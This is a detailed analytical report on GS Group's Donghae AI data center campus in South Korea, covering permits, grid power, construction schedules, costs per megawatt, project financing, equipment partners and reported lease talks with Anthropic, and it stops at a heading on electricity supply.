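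That is unlikely, because at the time the province was still looking for a way to supply the larger amount. On September 6, *'송전제약 PPA' 동해 GS AI데이터센터 전력 해법 될까* (이, 2026) described large-scale power supply as the project's key problem. The province was proposing to deliver the power in stages through two substations, Donghae and Bukpyeong. Three days later it signed a grid expansion MOU with Korea Electric Power Corporation (KEPCO), the state-controlled utility that runs the transmission network. *Gangwon State, KEPCO to Expand Power Infrastructure for AI Data Center* (Kim, 2026) called power supply the biggest obstacle to attracting AI data centers.

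It would be strange for reviewers to conclude in those same weeks that the grid could supply 1.2 GW at Donghae. They could have approved the full amount on condition that KEPCO expanded the grid first, but neither GS nor the province has mentioned one. 100 MW is the safer figure to use until someone publishes the decision.

Similar confusion arose over a group of data centers in Busan, on the southeast coast, where one company had approval for 180 MW and another for 120 MW. News coverage combined these into 300 MW, although only the first company later announced an electricity agreement, according to Breezeinflow's *Busan secures 300MW for Eco Delta City*. A power approval covers a specific applicant and a specific number of megawatts, which may differ from the reported size of the whole development.

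The change to the management plan concerns land, so no megawatt figure applies to it. Such a plan sets out, among other things, which kinds of business may occupy an industrial complex. A data center is not a factory, which is probably why the plan had to change. 배 lists the change among the main approvals but does not describe it. If it applies to GS's whole plot, it should also help with the other 600 MW planned there.

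### What the other 2.3 GW still needs

The remaining 600 MW at Bukpyeong needs building permits and, if the first grid assessment covered only 100 MW, at least one more assessment. GS already has a site for this part, and the city has handled one application for the same complex. A second assessment could still be much harder, because the load is six times as large.

The approvals needed for the other 500 MW of the first phase won't be clear until GS identifies the "additional land". Land inside the complex might need only another change to the management plan, while land outside it could need rezoning or permission to convert farmland or forest, depending on its current use. The 1.2 GW second phase has no announced site either, so GS presumably still needs every permit for it.

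KEPCO will need its own approvals for new lines and substations. Its MOU with the province covers cooperation on permits, consultations with other organizations and efforts to win public acceptance, Kim reported. GS could therefore have every permit for a building and still have to wait for power.

From March 2027, the special act lets GS use a combined application that includes the review of a project's energy use plan. Neither GS nor the province listed that review among the steps completed for the first 100 MW, though they may have left it out of their short accounts.

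### How the dates have changed

| When GS or the province gave the dates | First 100 MW | First phase, 1.2 GW | Full campus, 2.4 GW |
|---|---|---|---|
| June announcement | No separate date | By 2028 | By 2029 |
| July agreement | No separate date | 2028 | 2029 |
| September filing | None reported | By 2028 | None reported |
| November groundbreaking | Second quarter of 2028 | 2029 | 2030, in one newspaper |

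The 2030 date has the weakest support of any in the table. It comes from Seoul Economic Daily, as cited by Voltgrid News. GS and the province gave dates only for the first phase in their accounts of the groundbreaking. Data Center Map and Baxtel still list the second phase as finishing in 2029, which matches the summer plan.

Voltgrid News also notes that one outlet says the first 100 MW is due in the second quarter of 2028, and another says the first half of that year. These dates are compatible.

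The first phase has slipped from 2028 to 2029, but the exact delay is unclear because each date could mean any month of that year. Baxtel gives the original date as December 2028. If that is right, the delay could be between a few weeks and a year.

The capacity GS expects to have ready in 2028 has changed much more. In July GS expected 1.2 GW, but now only 100 MW has a definite date that year. More could be ready by the end of 2028, since GS plans to complete the rest in stages through 2029, according to 장.

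The July target was for the first phase to be operational, while the second-quarter target for the 100 MW is for completing the facility. Customers may then need time to install and test their GPUs, so the first AI work at Donghae could start some months later.

GS and the province gave the 2029 target in November without mentioning the earlier one. According to 박's report, the science ministry said only that completion will proceed in stages from 2028.

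Power supply may have caused the delay, but it does not explain the timing very well. The problem was already well known when GS repeated the 2028 date in its filing, six days after the province and KEPCO signed their MOU. GS may have carried over the June date without revising it. Or the plan to put 500 MW on additional land may have come later and added time for acquiring the land and getting permits.

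### How the province shortened the process

Governor Woo's first official order was to create a task force for AI data centers. The province then supported the grid assessment, the management plan change and the building permit as a package, according to 배. This can save time because the applicant and local offices can prepare for one decision while another is pending. The steps did not overlap completely, because the building permit procedure started after the grid assessment was finished, according to 김.

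President Lee's figure of three months for the main permits fits the dates if counted from the July agreement to a building permit in early October. The grid assessment took at most ten weeks from the agreement, less than half the 150 days the special act will allow. GS could have begun preparing its application before July, so the whole process may have taken longer.

The small size of the first part probably also helped. GS went ahead with 100 MW on a plot in an existing industrial complex and left the harder questions about land and power for later. The province deserves some credit for the speed, but at Donghae it has so far moved quickly only on the smallest part of the campus.

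SK also broke ground on its Ulsan data center only about five months after reaching an agreement with Amazon. SK's chairman, Chey, proposed the project to Amazon in June 2024, the companies reached an agreement in March 2025, and SK broke ground that August, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *SK Group breaks ground on AI-only data center in Ulsan* (2025). But SK had first spent nine months securing a large customer, while GS started building at Donghae without naming one.

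### Can GS build this fast?

GS has scheduled the first 100 MW for the second quarter of 2028, 16 to 19 months after the groundbreaking. The table compares this timeline with those of four other South Korean data centers.

| Data center | Capacity | Construction start | Due | Approximate time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Donghae, first part | 100 MW | November 2026 | Second quarter of 2028 | 16–19 months |
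| Ulsan | 103 MW | August 2025 | By 2029 | 40 months or more |
| Pohang, first phase | 40 MW | April 2026 (planned) | Late 2027 | 20 months |
| Gunsan, first part | 40 MW | By the end of 2026 (planned) | First quarter of 2028 | 12–15 months from the end of 2026 |
| Incheon | 50 MW | Fourth quarter of 2026 (planned) | First quarter of 2030 | 36–42 months |

The Ulsan capacity and completion date are from Daum's *SK Group, AWS join hands to build $5.13 billion AI data center*. The Gunsan dates are from w.media's *SGC Energy to build 300 MW AI data center in South Korea* (2026). Baxtel gives the Incheon schedule and Pohang's current completion date.

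GS plans to build about as much capacity as SK in less than half the time. Its schedule is close to Pohang's, but it plans two and a half times the capacity. Size alone does not determine construction time, since crews can work on several halls at once, and the 13-floor Incheon building may be a slower kind of project.

All of these dates are targets, and developers often miss their targets. Before construction began on Pohang's data center, Asia Business Daily reported that the city expected it to be complete in the first half of 2027. By October 2026 the target was late 2027, a delay of about half a year for a 40 MW building.

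GS has an experienced builder in GS E&C. The company completed its tenth data center, the 40 MW Epoch Anyang Center near Seoul, in January 2024, according to Asia Business Daily's *GS Construction's 10th Data Center*. The first phase at Donghae would have 30 times the Anyang center's capacity.

Finishing the first part in 2028 therefore looks ambitious but possible. The 2029 target for the whole first phase is much harder to meet, since GS would have to add another 1.1 GW, eleven times the capacity of the first part, in the 18 months after June 2028. It can do this only by putting up many buildings at once.

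If each building takes 19 months, the upper end of the schedule for the first, GS would have to start the last one by about the end of May 2028 to finish by the end of 2029. The first might not be complete by then. If permits again took 145 days, the time between the July agreement and the groundbreaking, GS would have to begin the permit process by early January 2028. At Ulsan's pace of 40 months, GS would have had to start the last building in August 2026, before it had a permit for the first.

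By the same calculation, the latest construction start for the second phase, which has a 2030 deadline, is about the end of May 2029. GS would then be starting the last buildings of the second phase while still finishing the first.

### Permits and due dates for each part

| Part | Capacity | Permit status | Due date |
|---|---|---|---|
| First part, at Bukpyeong | 100 MW | Building permit issued in October 2026; grid impact assessment finished by mid-September; under construction | Second quarter of 2028 |
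| Rest of the Bukpyeong site | 600 MW | No building permit announced; probably needs another grid assessment | In stages, by the end of 2029 |
| Rest of the first phase, on additional land | 500 MW | No permits announced; land not identified | In stages, by the end of 2029 |
| Second phase | 1,200 MW | No permits announced; site not identified | 2030, according to Seoul Economic Daily |

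## What will it cost, and who will pay?

GS expects to spend 15 trillion won on facilities for the first phase of the Donghae campus and 30 trillion won for both phases. GPUs, memory and other equipment could bring the total to 120 trillion won. GS plans to borrow about 80% of the first phase's cost and raise the rest as equity. It had not named a lender or an outside investor when construction began.

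### Three totals for one project

| Figure | What it covers | What it leaves out | Where GS gave it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 trillion won | Facilities for the first 1.2 GW | GPUs and memory; the second phase | September filing and October bond prospectus |
| 30 trillion won | Facilities for all 2.4 GW | GPUs and memory | June announcement |
| Up to 120 trillion won | Facilities and computing equipment for all 2.4 GW | Probably running costs and later replacement of GPUs | Statement at the groundbreaking |

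The 15 trillion won figure has the best support because GS put it in documents for investors. 김 found it in the September filing, and *GS, 한솔케미칼에 1533억 더 투자...하반기엔 AI 출자 확대* (전, 2026) reports it from the October 21 prospectus. The other two figures are company estimates for a campus that still lacks most of its site.

*GS그룹, 동해에 120조원 규모 AI 인프라 착공···1.2GW 데이터센터 첫 삽* (유, 2026) puts 120 trillion won next to 1.2 GW in its headline, but the article says 15 trillion won is for the first phase. Dividing the headline's two numbers would give a cost per megawatt twice GS's estimate. GS has not published a total for the first phase that includes equipment, but half of 120 trillion would be 60 trillion won.

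Dollar figures for the project also vary with the exchange rate. The Korea Times converted 120 trillion won to $89.79 billion in late November, or about 1,336 won to the dollar. At that rate, 15 trillion won is $11.2 billion and 30 trillion is $22.4 billion. In July, w.media had converted the same 30 trillion won to $19.9 billion. The dollar figure is higher at the November rate because the won had risen by about 13%, not because the project had become more expensive.

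The exchange rate could change the cost in won, though, because GPUs are mostly imported and priced in dollars. If GS based the 90 trillion won for equipment on dollar prices and July's exchange rate, the same equipment would have cost about 80 trillion won in November. That saving equals two-thirds of the cost of the first phase's facilities. A fall in the won would raise the cost.

### The cost per megawatt

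The facilities cost the same per megawatt in both phases, and the equipment costs three times as much:

15 trillion won ÷ 1,200 MW = 12.5 billion won per MW for facilities

(120 − 30) trillion won ÷ 2,400 MW = 37.5 billion won per MW for equipment

The total is 50 billion won ($37 million) per megawatt. If the full campus holds around a million GPUs, the equipment budget is about 90 million won ($67,000) per GPU, including its share of memory, servers and networking.

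The estimate for the facilities looks ordinary and is close to the cost of the Yongin center. Asia Business Daily's *POSCO E&C Signs MOU for Large-Scale AI Data Center in Yeongdo, Busan* reports that developers planned an 80 MW AI data center there for 1 trillion won, which is also exactly 12.5 billion won per megawatt. GS might hope to pay less per megawatt than a project a fifteenth the size of its first phase, since it can order transformers and chillers in bulk. But the Busan figure dates from May 2025, and it was also a planned cost.

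The total including equipment is on the low side. Han reported that the National AI Computing Center in Haenam will cost 2.5 trillion won. *Korea's sovereign AI factory is really a $10B financing story* (Hussain, 2026) puts Naver's planned 200 MW of AI computing at about $10 billion. Daum put the cost of SK's 103 MW Ulsan center at $5.13 billion, which is high enough that it probably includes the GPUs.

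| Project | Capacity | Cost, probably including chips | Cost per MW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Donghae, full campus | 2,400 MW | Up to 120 trillion won | 50 billion won |
| Haenam | 40 MW | 2.5 trillion won | 63 billion won |
| Ulsan | 103 MW | $5.13 billion (6.9 trillion won) | 67 billion won |
| Naver | 200 MW | About $10 billion (13.4 trillion won) | 67 billion won |

SK's estimate of 1,000 trillion won for its own 15 GW also comes to 67 billion won per megawatt. At these other projects' cost per megawatt, the Donghae campus would cost 150 to 160 trillion won, so it could exceed the stated "up to" 120 trillion.

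The companies may be measuring capacity differently. If GS's figure is grid intake and the PUE is 1.3, 50 billion won per megawatt becomes 65 billion per megawatt of IT load, almost the same as Naver and SK. This would not explain the gap with Haenam, whose 40 MW is a power supply, but a small public center may have costs that a large commercial campus can spread over more capacity. GS may also have assumed cheaper chips, or customers who don't fill every hall.

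### Who would buy the GPUs?

In South Korea, the tenant usually buys the computers. Data center companies there earn most of their money by renting out space, according to Samil PwC's *한국 AI 데이터센터 산업의 현재와 투자방향* (2026). The report lists servers, storage and network equipment as the tenant's property, while the operator owns the power equipment, backup batteries, generators and cooling.

GS's figures fit this model. The 15 and 30 trillion won cover roughly what an operator would own, and the other 90 trillion covers what a tenant would bring. In July, 박 described the 30 trillion won as direct investment and the 120 trillion as the size of the whole project. GS's financing plan covers only the 15 trillion won. GS therefore probably intends its customers to buy most or all of the GPUs, although it has not said so.

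Under this arrangement, GS and its lenders would spend a quarter of the 120 trillion won on facilities, and tenants would spend the rest on equipment. Tenants with that much equipment in a building have a strong reason to stay, at least until they need to replace it. GS would also avoid the risk that a new generation of GPUs makes the old ones hard to rent out.

GS could instead buy the GPUs and sell computing by the hour or under longer contracts. It could charge much more per megawatt, but it would need four times as much capital. It would also have to earn back the price of the chips within a few years, while the building and its power equipment can serve several generations of chips.

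A separate investor can also own the equipment. In October, the investment firm Brookfield agreed to set up a special-purpose company that will invest up to $9 billion in GPUs, data centers and other infrastructure for Naver's AI project, according to *네이버, 브룩필드와 90억달러 AI 인프라 계약…AI 팩토리 본격 추진* (변, 2026). The deal also met the last condition for a $1 billion equity investment by the chipmaker Nvidia. GS has announced nothing similar for Donghae.

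### How GS plans to finance the first phase

GS AI Infrastructure intends to raise about 20% of the 15 trillion won as equity and the rest mainly through project finance, according to 김 (2026), in *GS, '15조 AI데이터센터' 투자 시동…5년 만에 회사채 복귀*. That means about 3 trillion won of equity and 12 trillion won of debt.

In project finance, a company created for the project borrows the money and lenders expect to be repaid mainly from the project's income, whereas an ordinary corporate loan is a claim on the whole company. The developer first secures the land, permits, power supply, construction contract and leases. Lenders estimate how much rent will be left after running costs and decide how much debt it can support. They usually release the loan in installments as construction advances. Once the building opens, the project company uses its income to pay the running costs first, then the lenders, and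 finally the owners.

If the income falls short, the lenders can take over the project, but they normally can't claim the owners' other assets. GS could lose its equity in Donghae without having to repay the 12 trillion won. It would have less protection if the lenders demanded guarantees from it. South Korean lenders often ask the builder, here probably GS E&C, to guarantee that it will finish the work. GS has not published any loan terms, so it isn't yet clear how much of the risk the group would bear.

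If GS AI Infrastructure borrowed, for example, 12 trillion won at 6% and repaid it in equal installments over 15 years, it would need about 1.24 trillion won a year to make the payments. The 6% rate is an assumption, but a reasonable one. Three-year government bonds yielded 4.011% at the end of September (윤, 2026, *회사채 수요예측 1년 새 반토막⋯9월 2.5조 그쳐*), and a new data center business would have to pay more than the government. Lenders would also require the rent to exceed the loan payments by some margin.

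Tenants matter for the financing as well as the profits. With no tenant named, GS has little rental income to show lenders. The October prospectus says GS will build the first phase in stages to match its contracts with customers, 전 reported. Building in stages limits GS's risk, but it also means the first phase will be finished in 2029 only if GS signs customers for 1.2 GW. GS and the province did not mention that condition in their accounts of the groundbreaking.

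### What GS has paid so far

GS Corp.'s board decided on September 14 to put another 200 billion won into GS AI Infrastructure. GS paid 80 billion won on September 18 and scheduled the other 120 billion for the fourth quarter, according to 전. The 200 billion won is about 7% of the equity the first phase needs.

At the average cost per megawatt, the first 100 MW would cost 1.25 trillion won, of which 250 billion would be equity. The actual cost may be higher, because the first buildings often need roads, cables and substations that later ones can share.

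GS AI Infrastructure has already agreed to buy some of that shared equipment. On October 19 it disclosed a provisional contract worth 247.9 billion won with GS E&C, which will build underground transmission lines, cable ducts and substation facilities. The disclosure lists equity as the source of funds. The contract alone would therefore exceed the 200 billion won from GS, although payments will follow the progress of the work, which is expected to finish on December 31, 2028. GS AI Infrastructure will correct the price when the two companies sign the final contract.

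Some of the project's cost will be revenue for another GS company, the builder GS E&C. In July, Hana Securities analyst Kim Seung-jun expected GS E&C to win the contract and raised his target price for its shares from 45,000 to 52,000 won, according to *GS Engineering & Construction Corp Expected to Win Donghae Data Center Contract* (Kim, 2026). His forecast covers only the builder's orders, not whether the data center will make money.

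### Can GS afford its share?

GS Corp. might not have to provide all 3 trillion won of equity. According to the October prospectus, GS is considering letting outside investors provide part of it. Kim calculated that GS Corp.'s share would be about 1.5 trillion won if it held 50–51% of GS AI Infrastructure. The next table applies the same 20% equity share and half ownership to larger parts of the project.

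| What GS AI Infrastructure pays for | Total | Equity at 20% | Debt | GS Corp.'s half of the equity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First 100 MW, at average cost | 1.25 trillion won | 0.25 trillion | 1 trillion | 0.125 trillion |
| First phase, facilities | 15 trillion won | 3 trillion | 12 trillion | 1.5 trillion |
| Both phases, facilities | 30 trillion won | 6 trillion | 24 trillion | 3 trillion |
| Both phases, with GPUs and memory | 120 trillion won | 24 trillion | 96 trillion | 12 trillion |

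GS Corp. does not have enough cash to cover its 1.5 trillion won share of the first phase's equity. Its operations brought in 375.9 billion won in the first half of 2026, according to 전, and it paid 284.1 billion of that to shareholders as dividends, leaving 91.8 billion. At that rate, GS would need about eight years to save its share, but it plans to finish building in about three.

GS also spent a net 217.4 billion won on investments in the half-year, including 153.3 billion on additional shares in the chemical company Hansol Chemical. Dividends and investments together exceeded operating cash by 125.6 billion won. GS covered most of the gap with 100 billion won of net borrowing and drew the rest from its cash, which fell from 123.1 billion won at the end of 2025 to 97.5 billion at the end of June.

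But GS has plenty of room to borrow. Its liabilities were only 6.6% of its equity at the end of June. The rating agency NICE Investors Service counted 150.9 billion won of debt at the end of March, against 371.4 billion won of cash and similar assets. Borrowing the whole 1.5 trillion won would add about ten times the March debt, but GS would be starting from a very low level.

These figures cover only the holding company, not the cash and debts of the companies it owns. GS Corp.'s income comes largely from those companies' dividends, so its ability to pay depends on businesses such as oil refining, where profits can swing sharply. It could also cut its own dividend or sell assets. The Hansol Chemical stake is one candidate for sale, since GS classifies it as a simple financial investment.

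Ji Hyeong-sam, an analyst at NICE, expects steady dividends from the main subsidiaries to cover GS's regular costs and its equity investments in new businesses. Ji also called the company's financial flexibility excellent, citing its reputation, its stakes in other companies and the value of its headquarters, GS Tower. This assessment covers GS Corp.'s credit, but not the Donghae project or the 12 trillion won that GS AI Infrastructure hopes to borrow.

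GS looks able to pay for its half of the first phase's facilities if it borrows or brings in partners, and it could probably support the first 100 MW through a slow start. On the same loan terms as before, debt payments on the first 100 MW would be about 103 billion won a year, while GS had 91.8 billion won left after dividends over six months. GS Corp. could not support the whole first phase without tenants, because the annual payments of 1.24 trillion won would exceed all the cash from the holding company's operations. A project that included the GPUs would need far more outside money.

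### Lenders, investors and public money

GS returned to the public bond market in October for the first time in about five years, selling 50 billion won of two-year bonds and 100 billion won of three-year bonds. According to the prospectus, GS would use all the money to repay short-term debt due on October 29. The bonds therefore did not pay for the Donghae data center, although some coverage connected the two because of the timing. The sale may still make it easier for GS to borrow again later.

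NH Investment & Securities was the lead manager of GS's bond sale, according to 뉴스토마토's *NH투자증권, GS 단골 주관에 SK·한화 실적까지…DCM 선두 경쟁* (2026). This does not make it a lender to the campus. GS had planned to sell 100 billion won of bonds, or up to 150 billion if demand allowed. It sold the full 150 billion, which suggests that investors were willing to lend to the holding company.

Investors were still buying corporate bonds that autumn, but companies were offering fewer of them. In September, companies sought 2.5 trillion won through the process that gauges investors' demand for new bonds, about half as much as a year earlier, 윤 reported. Investors offered nearly six times that amount. Tension in the Middle East and higher oil prices had pushed up interest rates. Rates matter to GS even if lenders are willing, because an increase of one percentage point would add about 120 billion won to the first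 year's interest on 12 trillion won of debt.

SGC Energy, another South Korean energy company, decided in September to set up a private equity fund with Korea Investment & Securities for its smaller data center project in Gunsan, according to *SGC에너지, ‘AI 데이터센터’ 속도…사모투자합자회사 설립* (고, 2026). GS could use a similar fund to raise part of its 3 trillion won, but Voltgrid News found no financing partner named in coverage at the time of the groundbreaking.

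The government has not announced a grant, loan or tax break specifically for Donghae either. In June, a science ministry official told Edaily that the ministry was reviewing financial support for AI data centers in the 2027 budget. If Donghae became a special zone for AI data centers, a state credit guarantee could make lenders more willing to finance the campus, but it would move part of their risk to the public.

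## Who are the partners, and who will use the computing?

No company has publicly committed to using the Donghae campus. On November 30, 2026, two days after the groundbreaking, the Korea Economic Daily reported that Anthropic was negotiating to become the anchor tenant, a large customer that commits early to much of the capacity. GS has MOUs with four outside companies: LS Electric, POSCO, LG Uplus and Honeywell Technologies. All four would help GS build or run data centers, and none has announced plans to rent space in Donghae.

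### The four memoranda

장 lists the four companies together and gives the purpose of the MOUs as supplying equipment and designing and operating data centers.

| Company | Date of the MOU | What the company would do | Contract for Donghae |
|---|---|---|---|
| LS Electric | Announced August 10, 2026 | Supply transformers and switchgear; develop direct-current power systems | None announced |
| POSCO | November 11, 2026 | Supply steel and propose custom steel products | None announced |
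| LG Uplus | Not published; signed by November 28, 2026 | Not published separately | None announced |
| Honeywell Technologies | Not published; signed by November 28, 2026 | Not published separately | None announced |

LS Electric signed its MOU with the builder GS E&C, and the announcement does not mention Donghae. Under the MOU, LS Electric would provide a stable supply of very-high-voltage transformers, switchboards and gas-insulated switchgear for AI data centers that GS E&C leads, according to Asia Business Daily's *LS Electric and GS Engineering & Construction Target 'AI Data Centers'*. Switchgear connects and disconnects circuits, and sealing it in insulating gas makes it much more compact.

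The two companies also want to develop direct-current (DC) distribution. The grid delivers alternating current (AC), but chips run on DC. A conventional data center converts its power to DC at the backup batteries, back to AC to send it around the building, and to DC again at the racks. Each step loses some power as heat. A DC system converts the power near where it enters the building and sends it to the racks as DC. DC is harder to switch off safely because it lacks the moments of zero current, many times a second, that help a breaker interrupt AC. LS Electric sells solid-state breakers for this purpose and runs a factory in Cheonan entirely on DC. DC distribution could leave more of the grid power at Donghae for computing, but neither company has said that GS will install it there.

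GS E&C will need such equipment for the substation work it provisionally took on in October, so LS Electric is a plausible supplier. But the MOU is not exclusive. On September 2, LS Electric signed another with the data center operator KT Cloud that covers much of the same equipment, according to The Korea Times' *LS Electric, KT Cloud sign MOU to build AI data center infrastructure* (2026).

The steelmaker POSCO signed an agreement with GS at GS's headquarters in Seoul, according to *GS, 초대형 AIDC 인프라에 포스코 철강 더한다...‘글로벌 동맹’ 결성* (전, 2026). 배 reported that GS would handle planning, power, design, construction and cooling, that POSCO would contribute steel technology and a steady supply of material, and that the two would look for projects abroad together. POSCO intends to propose custom steel products early in the design of each project, according to EconoTimes' *Posco and GS Group Plan Joint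 Work on AI Data Center Construction* (2026). The agreement probably came too late to change much in the first 100 MW at Donghae, which already had its building permit, but the later buildings could still benefit.

Only the general purpose of the partnerships with LG Uplus and Honeywell Technologies is public. LG Uplus is a telecom company that also runs data centers, so it could help with operations and network connections. It may also compete with GS for customers, since it said in April 2025 that it would invest 615.6 billion won in an AI data center in Paju, near Seoul, according to Daum. Honeywell Technologies is an American automation company, and its most likely contribution is the control systems that monitor a building's power and cooling.

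LG Electronics is not one of the four, although it belongs to the same group as LG Uplus. It exhibited a cooling system at the groundbreaking and told President Lee that all the parts were South Korean, 이 reported. Exhibiting there is not evidence of a sale. LS Electric also exhibited, but it has an MOU.

### The talks with Anthropic

Reports on the day of the groundbreaking named no tenant, cloud company or GPU supplier. Two days later, the Korea Economic Daily cited investment-banking sources as saying that Anthropic and GS were close to a contract and were discussing specific terms for Anthropic to move in, according to Voltgrid News. The talks reportedly included a period of exclusive negotiating rights. Neither company had confirmed the talks. The reports give no capacity, price, lease length or start date.

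Accounts differ on whether the companies have signed a letter of intent, a document that sets out the main terms before a final contract. An early version of the Korea Economic Daily's story reported a letter of intent, but a later version said only that the companies were close to signing. On December 1, 윤 (2026), in *[특징주] GS, 앤트로픽 동해 AI 데이터센터 임차 협의에 6%↑* again reported a letter of intent, which included exclusive rights. Even if the letter exists, it probably doesn't oblige Anthropic to rent anything. Companies often make the exclusivity clause binding but remain free not to sign the lease.

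GS is also looking for other large technology companies as tenants, so the exclusivity presumably covers only part of the campus. It has hired the bank JPMorgan to find tenants and the accounting firm Samil PwC to review whether the project is viable, Voltgrid News reported. These hires suggest that GS is searching seriously but had no customer lined up when it designed the project.

After the news, GS shares were up 6.85%, at 76,400 won, 25 minutes after trading opened on December 1. Cho Jung-hyun, an analyst at IBK Investment & Securities, told 윤 that if the companies finish negotiating the deal, it would be clearer how GS would fund construction of the later parts of the campus, and he would be more likely to raise his forecasts of GS E&C's revenue for 2027 and 2028.

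A lease in Donghae would fit how Anthropic has been getting its computing. *앤스로픽 1조달러 돈잔치 ② 데이터센터 건설·전력·냉각 기대주는* (황, 2026) reports that Anthropic, besides its commitments with the three big cloud companies, is arranging its own data centers on third parties' sites instead of buying land and building on it. The Korea Economic Daily linked the Donghae talks to this approach, in which Anthropic contracts for both the space and the GPUs. If so, Anthropic would choose the chips for its part of the campus, and GS would have little reason to name a GPU supplier first.

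Anthropic has other options, though. It signed a lease in Kentucky with TeraWulf on November 5. According to press reports from the month before and the weeks after, it was also in talks over a site in Edmonton, Canada, and over power plant sites in Japan owned by the utility JERA. The Japanese sites could be an alternative to Donghae if Anthropic wants only one large location in the region. Anthropic had also looked at other places in South Korea, including the inland city of Gumi.

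No government body has said it will use the Donghae campus. The state's National AI Computing Center is in Haenam. The three universities that sent staff to the Donghae groundbreaking have announced no plans to rent computing there.

### Three business models

GS has said it wants to lease the data center to several big technology companies and hopes they will also invest in a joint venture. According to Voltgrid News, the venture would own the company that leases out and operates the data center, but 界面's *Anthropic据悉洽谈租赁韩国GS集团的AI数据中心* (2026) describes the venture as owning and operating the data center itself. Tenants with a stake would share any losses and have another reason to stay. The Korea Economic Daily's English edition said Anthropic might also take a stake.

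In the basic form of the data center business, a landlord rents powered space to tenants who bring their own computers. Before lending, banks usually want signed leases for much of the capacity, with rent due whether or not the tenants use the space. They also check how long each lease runs and whether the tenant can pay.

If GS borrowed 12 trillion won for the first phase at 6% over 15 years, as in the example above, it would need about 1.03 billion won ($770,000) of rent per megawatt each year to repay its lenders, assuming tenants fill the whole 1.2 GW. The rent would also have to cover running costs and any profit.

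The length of the lease matters as much as the rent. Anthropic's contracts typically run six to ten years, according to Financial News' *Anthropic Signs 6.2 Trillion Won AIDC Deal* (2026). On the same loan terms, GS would still owe about 70% of the 12 trillion won after six years and 43% after ten. Lenders would have to believe that the tenant would renew or that GS could find another tenant. Otherwise, they would have to insist on faster repayment and higher rent.

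A landlord can also build for one large customer, often a cloud company. This simplifies the design because the customer can specify the cooling and power for each rack. Racks in AI data centers can use 20 to 40 kilowatts, compared with 5 to 10 in ordinary ones, according to Korea JoongAng Daily. Some newer racks use far more. GS started construction without a confirmed tenant, so it must keep its design flexible or risk expensive changes later. With a single customer, however, the loan depends on one company's ability and willingness to pay.

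Anthropic has an arrangement of this kind with the investors Macquarie Asset Management and GIC, Singapore's sovereign wealth fund. In August they set up Theseus Infrastructure to build data centers and lease them to Anthropic under long-term agreements, starting in the United States, according to Macquarie (2026).

Lenders may want a guarantor as well as a lease with Anthropic. A guarantor promises to cover certain payments if the borrower or tenant fails to make them. In July, the developer Nexus Data Centers was in the final stages of talks with banks to borrow $15 billion for a Texas campus linked to Anthropic, with Google as guarantor, according to 김 (2026), *WSJ "앤스로픽 데이터센터에 150억 달러 조달 추진…구글이 보증*. Nobody has reported a guarantor for Donghae, and without one a lease with Anthropic might be worth less to GS's lenders.

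The third model is to buy GPUs and sell computing by the hour. SK Telecom offers GPU rental alongside customized data centers, according to ComSoc Techblog, and Naver plans to sell foreign customers a package of GPUs and operating expertise. Customers who pay by the hour can leave at any time, so lenders would want large advance contracts or a guarantee from the parent company. The operator also needs software to keep thousands of GPUs busy. An industry official quoted by Han considered this software more decisive than a data center's size. GS has not described such a business for Donghae and has less experience in this area than Naver or SK Telecom.

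For comparison, Anthropic agreed to pay the British AI cloud company Nscale $45 billion over six years for 460 MW, Financial News reported (about 62 trillion won, not the 6.2 trillion in the headline). That is $16.3 million per megawatt each year, or about 21 times the rent GS would need to cover its loan payments. A price that high almost certainly includes the GPUs.

### How SK found a customer for Ulsan

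When SK Group launched its Ulsan project on June 20, 2025, it presented Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business, as its main partner in a 7 trillion won data center.

| | Ulsan | Donghae |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | SK Group | GS Group |
| Main customer | AWS, after an agreement in March 2025 | None confirmed; Anthropic reportedly in talks |
| Construction start | August 2025 | November 2026 |
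| Planned capacity | 103 MW | 100 MW first, then 1.2 GW and 2.4 GW |
| Estimated cost | 7 trillion won, probably including GPUs | 15 trillion won for the first phase, without GPUs |
| First operation | Late 2027, in phases | After completion of the first 100 MW in the second quarter of 2028 |

Korea JoongAng Daily reported that AWS agreed to invest after checking that SK could manage the construction, operations and energy supply, and that SK said it had faced fierce competition from elsewhere in Northeast Asia. SK's chairman, Chey, met Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, three more times after first proposing the project. SK could also offer power from a group company's gas-fired plant nearby.

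SK was still building the Ulsan center when President Lee visited it in November 2026. SK's published schedule is to open the first part in late 2027 and have the whole center operating by 2029. The first part would take a little over two years to build, which is longer than GS has allowed for its first 100 MW.

The comparison helps GS in one respect, because a large American company chose a site in South Korea far from Seoul. But AWS can spread the Ulsan center's capacity among many cloud customers, while Anthropic mostly needs computing for its own models. If Anthropic's growth slowed or it found cheaper capacity elsewhere, it would have fewer ways to use space in Donghae. SK also had to find a customer for only about 100 MW, while GS needs customers for twelve times as much to fill its first phase.

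### Can GS fill a gigawatt far from Seoul?

Korea Pro's *South Korea seeks to turn AI data center investment into new export* (2026) describes the government's hope of making AI data centers a source of export growth. That growth depends on foreign customers. President Lee argues for moving first, which for Donghae amounts to a bet that global companies will invest early if South Korea has power and buildings ready before its neighbors do.

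Anthropic's spending makes the bet look reasonable. Financial News reports that by late August, Anthropic had committed about $315 billion in 2026 to secure more than 6 GW of AI infrastructure. GS's first phase is less than a fifth of that.

Evidence from South Korea's existing market is less encouraging for a remote site. KT Cloud took all 60 MW of a data center in Ansan, near Seoul, Voltgrid News reported. According to Financial News (2025), SK and AWS planned more AI data centers in Incheon and Gyeonggi Province, both in the capital region, and SK Telecom was pursuing one of less than 50 MW in Seoul. These projects suggest that companies still want to be near the capital when they can get enough power there. But SK also signed an MOU with OpenAI for a data center in the southwest, so foreign AI companies are at least willing to consider other regions.

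Distance from Seoul should matter less for AI than for many other uses. Donghae is a little under 200 kilometers away, and a signal in optical fiber could travel a straight route there and back in about two milliseconds. Real cables take longer routes, but someone using a chatbot wouldn't notice the delay. Training a model doesn't require users nearby. A bank that keeps two copies of its records synchronized, or a company whose technicians often visit its servers, has better reasons to pay for a site near Seoul.

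The size of the campus is a bigger problem than its location. If Anthropic took 460 MW, as it did from Nscale, it would fill 38% of the first phase and leave 740 MW. To fill the rest, GS would need seven customers that each take as much capacity as the Ulsan center has, or one or two on Anthropic's scale. If Kim Byung-kwon is right to doubt domestic demand, most of these customers would have to come from abroad.

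If lenders require leases before GS starts the last building of the first phase, GS has about 18 months from the groundbreaking to sign tenants for all 1.2 GW.

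## Where will the electricity come from?

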